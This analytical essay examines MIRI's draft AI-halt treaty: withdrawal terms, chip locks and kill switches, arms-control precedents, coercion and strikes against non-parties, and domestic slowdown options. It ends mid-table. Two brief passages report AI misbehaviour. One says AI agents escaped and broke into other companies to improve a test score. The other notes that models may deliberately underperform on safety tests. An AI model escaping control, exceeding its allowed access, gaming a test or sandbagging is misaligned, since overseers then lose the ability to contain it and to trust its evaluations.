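Article XV of MIRI's draft adds much heavier duties to the ordinary withdrawal clause. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, cooperate with inspectors until they can certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after withdrawal. To get that certificate, it must either move every covered chip cluster and all equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into the control of an approved body, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. After it leaves, other members may still take protective actions against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

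According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a covered cluster is anything more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The duty therefore extends to almost every AI data centre in the country, including those that run tool AI for hospitals and factories. A member may keep its chips if they are monitored, but a country that leaves may keep only small, scattered groups of them. On paper, no country could gain an advantage in AI by leaving.

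Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The closest precedents cover only parts of them. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 for a nuclear test, three years after the country announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The draft goes further because one withdrawal could set off others, and because it aims to make a departure safe enough that nobody feels a need to attack the country that left.

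Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal releases a country from any further performance of a treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article XV of the draft puts the dismantling inside the 12-month notice period, when the country is still a member and bound to do it. But the draft sets no schedule within that period. A government could lawfully do nothing until the eleventh month, then announce that the work was taking longer than expected. Milestones would close this gap. For example, the treaty could require inspectors to seal all the clusters within 30 days and the country to remove half of them by the sixth month.

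A second gap appears if the United States or China withdraws. They would be the first members of the executive council, which approves where the chips go and must agree by consensus before inspectors can make a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Article XV does not suspend the withdrawing country's seat, so that country could veto inspections of its own sites throughout the notice period. The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have avoided this because its 15-member council approved inspections by majority vote. The simplest fix is to remove a member's vote on its own withdrawal from the day it gives notice.

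### Hardware that other countries can disable

A country that physically possesses its chips can refuse to hand them over. Scher and colleagues suggest three optional additions for members worried about this, though their draft includes none of them.

American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. The switches might not work, but if they did, they would take effect within minutes. Either government might also use them in a dispute unrelated to AI, such as a crisis over Taiwan, and each might be tempted to act first. If both used their switches, the two countries would lose their AI services, which would be very expensive but would not restart the race.

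Members could instead build new chips with locks that stop them from working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. If a country withdrew, the others would stop renewing, and its locked chips would stop working without anyone sending a command. The approvals could run out gradually, leaving time to correct a mistake. However, the locks would apply only to chips made after the rule began, so if countries replaced a fifth of their chips each year, 60% would still have no lock after two years. A country with time and good engineers might also learn to remove the locks, and would have to succeed only once.

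The third option is to keep important AI hardware in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A country that left would then have no chips to hide. But this would give a foreign government control over much of the country's computing, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that for systems its armed forces or banks depend on. They would also have trouble finding a host that both trusted and neither could intimidate.

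Chip locks look like the most practical of the three, mainly because countries could introduce them as they replace old chips in the normal course. All three have to be in place before any country wants to leave, since a government already considering withdrawal will not agree to them.

### Finke's four months

Finke bases the notice period on the case in which a member would most need to leave. In that case, a non-party that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be free of the agreement early enough to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is short but not unusual, as it would fall at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86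 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

The figure depends on how large a data centre the non-party needs. Finke assumes the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. About 300 H100s running at 40% of full speed could reach it in 100 days. A country that already had the chips and a building with enough electricity could probably install them in a few weeks. Finke notes that construction times would be shorter at a smaller scale. Under MIRI's limit, a notice period derived this way would be so short that it would hardly restrain anyone.

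Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because a capable non-party might exist. Otherwise Finke would leave it out, given the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an odd model for this because, although it had no clause for one country to leave alone, it let any member end the whole treaty with two years' notice from the end of 1934, and suspend most of its obligations during a war. Finke also argues that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom to change their minds. A government with no lawful exit might cheat in secret, which would be worse for the others than an open withdrawal.

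### The same eight months, from both sides

Suppose a non-party starts building a data centre on 1 January and opens it on 1 May. A member of the halt agreement learns of this on 1 January and gives notice of withdrawal that day. If the agreement requires four months' notice, the member is no longer bound by the limit when the centre opens. If it requires 12 months, the member must keep its developers under the limit until the following January. The non-party could finish two 100-day training runs in the eight months between the opening and that date.

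A member would rarely learn of the project on its first day. The table shows how long the member would remain bound by the limit after the centre opened if it gave notice later.

| When the member gives notice | 12 months' notice | 4 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| The day construction starts | 8 months | None |
| Two months later | 10 months | 2 months |
| The day the centre opens | 12 months | 4 months |

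If a non-party built a data center in 12 months, as in the fastest gigawatt-scale plan, a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the agreement by the time the data center opened, even under MIRI's terms. But Article XV would have required the member to give up its chips, so withdrawing would not let it compete with the non-party. Members would have to stop the non-party through pressure or force. If they could not, MIRI's draft would leave them no lawful way to catch up.

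Suppose that no country outside the agreement is involved and a member plans to leave in bad faith. It spends a year designing a large model, collecting data, hiring staff and arranging electricity, none of which breaks the limit on training. The other members have not prepared and would need 12 months to get ready. When the first country gives notice on 1 January, the others give notice the same day.

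With four months' notice, every country is free to train on 1 May, but only the first is ready, so it gets an eight-month head start. With 12 months' notice, the others have time to prepare, and all can start together. A short notice period therefore removes an eight-month handicap in the first case and creates one of the same length in the second.

Which case matters more depends on who has joined. If the United States and China are both members and control the supply of advanced chips, a planned exit by one of them is more likely than a surprise from outside, so long notice protects members better. Finke's four-month notice period makes sense for an agreement that capable countries have refused to join and whose members cannot monitor those countries.

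MIRI's terms also have a flaw in the second case. If the first country leaves and keeps its chips in breach of Article XV, any member that then leaves must still dismantle its own. The honest countries would do better to stay in and use Article 60 to suspend their obligations, since a refusal to dismantle would clearly be a material breach. The agreement should explicitly give them the right to suspend, with a shorter wait than the usual three months.

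### Four withdrawals

Governments have invoked withdrawal or termination clauses in several major arms control treaties. In the four cases below, no country permanently reversed its decision during the notice period.

| Exit | Notice required | Date of notice | End of obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| North Korea, NPT | 3 months | 12 March 1993; revived 10 January 2003 | Disputed |
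| United States, ABM Treaty | 6 months | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| United States, INF Treaty | 6 months | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |

Japan is the closest real example of the bad-faith case. The naval treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and gave Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the note that accompanied Japan's notice, objected to these ratios and denied that Japan had any intention of "naval aggrandisement". But two months earlier, the Japanese naval staff had asked for designs for a much larger battleship. Japan used the notice period to finish the plans, kept to the battleship limit until the treaty expired, and started building the *Yamato*, of about 65,000 tons, in November 1937.

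The other governments also used the two years. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) noted that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936 and offered to negotiate in the meantime. The treaty (text hosted by the online library ibiblio) also required all members to meet within a year of the notice. Japan walked out of the resulting conference in January 1936, but the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March.

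The new treaty's "escalator clause" let members exceed its limits, after consulting each other, if a non-party did. When Japan refused in 1938 to say what it was building, they raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could similarly let members train models as large as those an inspector had confirmed in a non-party country. Members could then respond within weeks without leaving and continue inspecting each other, so the agreement could keep a long notice period for everything else. MIRI would rightly object that the least cautious country would set the limit for everyone. Negotiators would therefore also need a ceiling that no escalation could exceed.

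The United States left the ABM Treaty because of countries outside it. President Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", but he did not accuse Russia of breaking it. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates the notice of withdrawal to 13 December 2001. The United States left six months later to build its missile defence system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), and Russia called the decision a mistake. American crews started work on missile silos in Alaska two days after the treaty ended. The withdrawal was lawful and orderly. The notice period changed nothing, because Russia could not offer anything that would remove the threat Bush had named. If a country left an AI halt out of fear of a non-party, the remaining members would likewise be unable to offer anything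 that would remove that threat.

In the INF case, the six-month notice period lost most of its effect on the first day. American officials had concluded that Russia was secretly developing a banned missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States gave notice and suspended its participation on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its own the same day. The United States offered to reconsider if Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance" within the six months, according to an article in The Moscow Times (2019) that set out the American case. Russia denied any violation, so the offer had no effect.

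The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged in *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) that it had started research on ground-launched missiles before the withdrawal, within the treaty's limits. It tested one 16 days after the treaty ended. An AI company could likewise plan a large training run throughout the notice period. If members also accuse each other of cheating, they may suspend the halt at once, however long the notice period is.

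North Korea's first notice, in March 1993, had the best result of the four cases, at least for a while. North Korea cited American and South Korean military exercises and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency for special inspections, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011). American diplomats opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors, and the freeze lasted until late 2002. The three-month notice period was useful because North Korea wanted things the United States could provide.

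In January 2003 North Korea announced a second withdrawal, to take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 before suspending it. Other governments never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement can prevent this kind of shortened notice with one sentence requiring a country that cancels or suspends its notice to restart the full notice period.

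### Would a country dismantle its chips?

None of these four governments had to surrender anything when it withdrew, so their cases don't directly test Article XV's main duty. A country that leaves in order to build more powerful AI has just declared that its supreme interests are at stake, and it needs its chips to protect them. It is unlikely to destroy those chips because a treaty it is rejecting requires it to. Governments also remember that Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and that Russia later invaded it.

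A country might comply if it was leaving for a reason other than racing, such as the cost of inspections or a trade dispute, or if it was too weak to resist the remaining members. Neither condition applies to the United States or China leaving in order to race. Dismantling would be especially costly for the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, nearly all of them in private hands. Its constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, so Congress might have to find hundreds of billions of dollars.

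The duty would be useful even if no country honoured it. Under an ordinary clause, a country that has given notice can claim peaceful intentions until the last day, as Japan did. If it had to let inspectors seal its clusters within 30 days of giving notice, the others would learn 11 months before the exit whether it meant to race. If it refused, it would be in breach while still a member, and the others could lawfully suspend their own obligations and start preparing. An early deadline matters more for this warning than complete dismantling. Sealing chips is also much easier for a country to accept than destroying them, because it could use them again if it changed its mind.

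### Do strict terms keep countries out?

Harsh exit terms may discourage governments from joining, though a long notice period alone doesn't seem to. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, and all the major space powers have joined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also requires a year's notice and does not let a country leave while it is in an armed conflict. No nuclear-armed country has joined, but those countries object to disarming, not to the exit terms. Requiring a country to give up hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware when it leaves could be a stronger deterrent than a notice period.

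*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require members to deny non-parties AI chips that could be used to work towards superintelligence, and non-parties would face the same protective actions as countries that had left. A small country would therefore be no worse off for joining and leaving than for never having joined. The withdrawal terms would mainly deter countries strong enough to keep their chips as outsiders, which means the United States and China.

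Whether strict terms are worth that risk depends on how long the halt has to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that both countries join is 80% under lenient terms and 50% under strict ones, and that the chance of one of them leaving is 15% a year under lenient terms and 5% under strict ones.

| Years after the talks | Chance of a working halt, lenient terms | Chance of a working halt, strict terms |
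|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 45% |
| 5 | 35% | 39% |
| 10 | 16% | 30% |

Strict terms become the better choice after a little over four years. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and Finke proposes one of five years, so each may have chosen roughly the right kind of terms for the halt they want. The comparison assumes that strict terms make leaving less likely. If the two countries expected to ignore the duty to dismantle, strict terms would do much less to prevent withdrawal, but they might still discourage a government that took its legal obligations seriously from joining.

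Negotiators could also tighten the withdrawal terms over time. For the first two years, a member might leave with four months' notice and keep its chips. After that, it would have to give 12 months' notice and let inspectors seal its clusters. A hesitant government could then try the agreement before committing, and other members would have two years to install chip locks. But the date of the change would become an obvious moment to leave, so members would need to settle any serious complaints before then.

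## Pressure and force against countries that stay outside

Countries that have halted can respond to failed talks by trying to stop everyone else. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, members would deny AI chips to outsiders from the start, and Article XII would let them go as far as sabotage and air strikes against a country that tried to build superintelligence. Such pressure could probably hold back a small state but is much less likely to work on China. Most lawyers would consider the strikes illegal.

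### From diplomacy to air strikes

| Measure | What members would do | How an outsider could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Offer supervised computing and technical help in return for joining | Hold out for a better offer |
| Export controls | Refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Smuggle chips or make its own |
| Sanctions | Restrict trade, freeze assets, ban imports of its AI services | Trade with other outsiders |
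| Visa bans | Refuse entry to its officials and researchers | Train and recruit people elsewhere |
| Sabotage | Hack AI projects, seize or disable chips | Disconnect, disperse and guard its data centres |
| Military strikes | Destroy data centres and hardware | Build underground, retaliate |

Under MIRI's proposal, richer members would help pay for monitoring, which small countries would find expensive. The proposal would also fund safer jobs for former AI developers, so that outsiders would have to pay more to hire them. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

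The export controls would apply to every country outside the agreement, including those with no AI project. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They would also be cautious about selling the equipment to each other, because chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement.

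### What Article XII allows

Article XII calls sabotage and military force "protective actions". A member could take such action if it had "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence or imminently intended to. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members would first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members could not use protective action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

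The acting country would have to publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permitted. In it, the country would explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they were met. It would also have to stop if the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, if inspectors verified that the chips had been surrendered or destroyed, or if the country itself decided that the threat had passed.

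The executive council would review each action afterwards. If it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could impose extra monitoring on the country responsible, require it to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, the two members most able to carry out a strike. If it reached these findings by consensus, as it would when approving inspections, either country could block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *Article XII* on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the parties. Negotiators should restore that duty so that other members would at least learn what the council concluded.

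Under the draft, inspectors could enter a suspected site only if the United States and China both agreed, but a single member could bomb the site without asking anyone. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. To reduce the risk of a similar mistake, the agreement could require a member to request an inspection first, and to use force only if the country refused or the inspectors confirmed that the project existed. This would cause little delay, because the draft gives members 24 hours to admit inspectors.

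Members would accept Article XII when they joined, promising not to treat a proper protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to another state's use of force on its territory, and the precedent of Cyprus is discouraging. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could take action to restore the settlement it created. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there.

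Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a country that has not accepted them. A country outside the treaty could therefore treat an air strike as an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies for help. It could not complain through the draft's dispute procedure, which is open only to members.

Article XII would still change how other countries treated a non-party. If the United States bombed a data centre in a small country outside the agreement, China would already have promised not to punish the United States for it. The small country would therefore have lost many of its possible defenders.

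### The chip-coalition argument

MIRI's case for a coalition without universal membership rests on how few countries can get advanced chips on their own. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

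An outsider could still rent chips through the cloud, but the chips would be in members' data centres, where inspectors could check that nobody was using them to train a large model. Scher and colleagues add that members could deny outsiders access to their cloud services and AI models, which would also make the models harder for outsiders to distil.

The argument is weaker for chips that an outsider already owns. Suppose a country has 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 35 times MIRI's limit. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, about 3,300 would be left after five years.

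Better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. If training efficiency tripled every year, the remaining chips would achieve about 80 times as much after five years as the full stock does today. Even if it grew by only 50% a year, they would achieve about 2.5 times as much. The country's effective computing power would fall only if efficiency improved by less than 25% a year.

Algorithmic efficiency would probably improve more slowly than in the past, because members would ban much of the research that drives it and an isolated country would have to do its own. MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to compensate with better algorithms. That is plausible for a country with a few hundred chips, but not for one with 10,000, which could exceed the limit in about three days. Besides imposing an embargo, members would therefore have to try to buy, monitor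 or disable the chips that outsiders already had. MIRI recognizes part of this problem and considers it vital that countries with many advanced chips join.

### A small state, an American ally and China

The plan would work best against a small state with no chip industry and few chips. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to defy a clear warning from the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), however, argues that threats will not deter some powerful actors because the promise of winning is too attractive, so the coalition must make building superintelligence impossible, much as wartime alliances set out to defeat an enemy.

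Sanctions impoverished North Korea but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. Syria built a reactor with North Korean help and did not rebuild it after Israel bombed it in 2007. A small state trying to build superintelligence would be more like Syria, because North Korea could mine its own uranium, but no small state could replace advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

The United States has more influence over an ally, if it is willing to use that influence. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after American officials warned that the purchase would damage the alliance. Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988, also under American pressure. But Israel built nuclear weapons despite American objections in the 1960s, and the United States eventually stopped pressing.

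An ally could also do more damage from outside than a small state. If the Netherlands kept selling lithography machines to any buyer, or South Korea kept selling memory chips, the embargo would be much less effective. The United States could respond by restricting exports of the American parts and software those companies need, but this would hurt companies that its own chip supply depends on.

Using force against an ally would be close to unthinkable, and Article XII could also leave the United States with conflicting obligations. The United States would have promised not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, but if China struck a data centre in a NATO country outside the agreement, the North Atlantic Treaty would commit it to help the victim of an armed attack. Article 8 of that treaty forbids members to make conflicting promises, so negotiators would have to resolve this before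 any NATO country signed.

Chip controls alone could not stop China. It already has far more chips than it would need to exceed MIRI's limit, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has its own emerging chip supply chain. It has trailed American companies by only about seven months despite years of American restrictions. Tighter controls would probably still slow it down, since it has about a ninth as much AI computing power as the United States.

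China can also retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. In April 2025, it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, and the two governments agreed on a truce the following month. Sanctions would probably take too long anyway. The Security Council first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not agree to the main nuclear deal until 2015, whereas China might need only seven to 13 months to catch up with a United States that had halted.

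If China stayed out, the coalition would also find it harder to control the other countries outside it, because China could sell them chips. MIRI's argument is therefore of little use if talks between the United States and China fail.

### Whether the law permits force

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Article XII of its draft agreement, MIRI relies on Article 51 and asserts that self-defence against superintelligence may require acting first. MIRI's summary says that Article XII "acknowledges the right of states" to conduct narrow, targeted operations.

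Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. Some say an attack must already have begun. Many others allow a response to an imminent attack, but few accept a right to use force against a danger that might appear later. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Are the US attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities lawful?* warns that such a right would let any state wage war over a hypothetical attack.

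Many lawyers thought the 2025 strikes on Iran failed even the looser test. Israel attacked on 13 June to remove what its prime minister called a threat to its "very survival", according to Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June and said it was defending Israel, so its legal case depended on Israel's. Within hours of Israel's attack, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic judged it almost certainly illegal, according to a paper from the Israel Democracy Institute. Legal scholars who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, found no basis for preventive self-defence in the UN Charter or customary law.

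Defenders of the strikes mainly argued that Israel and Iran were already at war, so the June attack was only a new stage of that war, and that Israel was using its last chance to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Israel had given a justification similar to the second for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned that attack.

A strike on an AI project would be harder to justify in some ways. The coalition would usually be at peace with the country it attacked. The right of self-defence is a response to attacks, and that country's government might not intend to harm anyone, since MIRI mainly fears that developers will lose control by accident. International law also allows a plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, but most lawyers think it cannot excuse a war.

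American and British officials have argued that whether a threat is imminent depends partly on whether there will be another chance to act. That argument would be stronger for AI than it was for Iran if a superintelligence really could prevent anyone from acting later. But members could not settle whether using force is lawful by signing Article XII, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties take priority over its duties under other treaties.

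The UN Security Council could make a strike lawful by authorizing it, but any of the five permanent members can veto that. If all five agreed that the danger was real, the Council could authorize force against a small state. It could not authorize force against China, which has a veto, and the United States would probably use its own veto to protect its allies. Lawful force would therefore be available mainly against countries that an embargo could probably stop anyway.

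Sabotage raises fewer legal problems. According to Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, secretly corrupting a rival's training data is unlikely to count as a use of force, as are most other cyber operations. A government could carry out such operations without claiming self-defence, though they might still violate the other country's sovereignty. Many people argue that Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was a use of force, but even in that case no state has officially said so.

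Countries already at war would also have to follow the rules on what they may target. Moffet and Travers (2026) describe in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* how Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Moffet and Travers conclude that such attacks are generally illegal, because the same building may serve an army, a bank and a hospital, and a bomb can't hit only one customer's servers.

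Attacking a site used only to train AI would be less of a problem for nearby civilians, but the attacker would still have to show that the site contributed to military action. Article XII asks members to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter because they forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission requires it.

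### What the strikes on Iran achieved

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but inspectors had never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites by November 2026, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The strikes set back the programme and left other countries knowing less about what remained of it.

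The same thing happened in Iraq. Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of December 1998. UN inspectors left just before it began and did not return for almost four years. Without them, American officials came to believe that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes, and this belief was their main reason for invading in 2003.

Losing inspectors would be at least as serious for an AI halt as for nuclear controls, because a small data centre is easier to hide than an enrichment plant. A strike on a data centre might also gain less time than one on an enrichment plant, because a country that could still get chips might replace the data centre within months. Members would therefore need a working chip embargo before a strike could cause much delay.

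Threats can also wreck talks that have only stalled. Iran agreed to negotiate after President Trump threatened force in the spring of 2025, so a threat may help start talks. But Israel attacked Iran during those talks. In early 2026, the Omani mediator announced that Iran had agreed never to hold material for a bomb, and the United States and Israel attacked hours later, according to Middle East Eye. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) that by November Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring while it faced military threats.

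A threat works only if the threatened country expects to be safe once it complies. The coalition could therefore promise not to sabotage or strike any country that admitted inspectors and stayed below the limits, even if it refused to sign the treaty. A government that objected to the treaty but had no AI project could then avoid attack without dropping its objection.

Limited force can also escalate. The American strikes of June 2025 targeted three Iranian nuclear sites. The 2026 attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and targeted its president and military chief of staff, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. Article XII would forbid an attack meant to change a government, but the United States could block a finding by the council, so an American president who ordered such an attack would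 have little to fear from it.

### Enforcement against a nuclear-armed rival

WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026) reported in September that an American expert had suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough in superintelligence. Unlike Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, China has hundreds. It could respond by attacking American data centres or bases, and neither government could be sure how far the exchange would escalate.

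Some advocates of a halt accept that risk. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME, which said countries in an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The essay also accepted some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary. This follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably consider the strike more dangerous than the data centre.

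In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that threats of sabotage could restrain a racing power even without a treaty. For the case where the United States is racing, Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that such threats would restrain the United States.

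The roles would be reversed if the United States had halted and China had not. A government that had halted out of fear would already be convinced of the danger, so with Delaney's other two figures unchanged, the chance of success would be about 36%. But China might be more or less willing to back down than the United States, and a government could easily misjudge which.

Delaney also notes that AI development has no obvious line that would justify an attack if a country crossed it. A country could enlarge its training runs gradually, move them underground, or spread them across many sites. A treaty's compute threshold would help with gradual growth by giving members a line to enforce, but it would not make an attack on a nuclear power any safer.

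A country that has halted may also lose the means to make a rival halt. Its best tools for cyberattacks include its AI models, which would stop improving while the rival used newer models to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. The halted country's control over chips would weaken as the rival learned to make more of them. Meanwhile, evidence of a dangerous project would probably become clearer, so the government might not be sure enough to act until its options were much worse.

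A country that halts would keep some of its leverage, because missiles, sanctions and export controls do not depend on having the most advanced AI. A halt could also still allow tool AI for defending computer networks. A coalition would have more leverage than a country alone. The United States controls much of the design of AI chips, but it needs Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to enforce an embargo. A government that plans to rely on enforcement should agree on an embargo with those countries before it halts, while it still has its full lead and newer models to offer in return.

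## Slower development and preparation while talks are blocked

A government that cannot stop its rival or maintain a halt alone does not have to race at full speed. It could let its companies continue at a limited pace, let them resume under strict national rules, or take over the work itself. Under any of these options, it can also prepare for a better opportunity to negotiate a treaty.

### Slowing the frontier

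Under a slowdown, companies keep building more capable models, but the government limits how fast. The country's lead shrinks each month by the difference between its rival's pace and its own. Suppose it starts six months ahead and drops to half its former pace. If the rival keeps moving at the leader's old pace, the lead falls to three months after half a year and is gone after a year. If the rival slows just as much because it has less to copy, the lead doesn't shrink.

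*America First* suggests a less demanding version, in which American companies delay the release of new capabilities but slow their internal work much less. That would protect their lead but leave the most capable models inside the companies, where they can still do harm. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

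A government could instead slow only the most dangerous work. Plan A, the proposed US–China deal with mutual audits, would ban rapid acceleration driven by automated AI research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that this ban is expected to delay superintelligence until around 2040. The deal would also require frontier training centres to publish their methods. Rodriguez and Cox report that the equipment for verifying the deal would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A country acting alone could copy the ban, but publishing its methods would give away its lead.

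A country that slows down loses some of its lead and gets the benefits of better AI later. Slowing down postpones the danger without removing it, so it helps only if someone uses the time. A later treaty remains possible, though each year of progress makes its limits harder to verify. A slowdown is also a weak signal to a rival, who may not be able to tell whether a company is holding back or stuck.

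### Resuming under strict national rules

Under strict rules, companies could train a larger model only after their existing ones had passed safety and security tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports a similar rule that would make a company that fails pause frontier training until it can pass. A country with such rules would therefore lose little of its lead if every model passed, but its frontier training would halt again if none did.

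*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI report (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists further measures that could reduce racing between companies in one country. The government could allocate chips centrally, limit the number of developers, or make companies share windfall profits so that they lose less by coming second.

The main weakness of this option is the tests. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer may put little effort into finding dangerous capabilities, or give outside testers a weaker version of the model. The model may also deliberately underperform. Even a test done in good faith shows only what the testers got the model to do, and nobody knows how to establish the most it could do. Strict rules would therefore catch careless companies more reliably than they would catch a misaligned model.

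Regulations would also help a later treaty, because the country would already have inspectors, records of training runs, and companies used to inspections and record-keeping. China would also have less reason to feel threatened by regulated companies than by a government project.

### Resuming in a government-run project

A government could also gather its leading developers, chips and researchers into one project. Barnett and Scher compare this to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion a year, much less than American private investors put into AI in 2025. The government would probably have to take over the companies' chips and staff rather than try to outspend them.

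A single project could have better security than several companies, and it would end the race between them. But Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail, and most would be catastrophic. China might overtake it or go to war over it. Terrorists might obtain its models. Progress might stall for lack of chips, or the resulting AI might be misaligned. Even an AI that worked as intended might not overcome another country's nuclear deterrent, or it might give a small group the means to seize power at home.

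A single project could both help and hinder a later treaty. One organization is easier to stop than five companies, and its engineers could switch to building verification systems. But its leaders would have to give up an unusual amount of power, and by then China might have started a similar project in response. If a government chooses this option, it should decide before the project starts who can order it to stop, and that person should not be the one running it.

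### Where a failed plan may end up

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies continue with little interference, much as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They rate the risks as follows:

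| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
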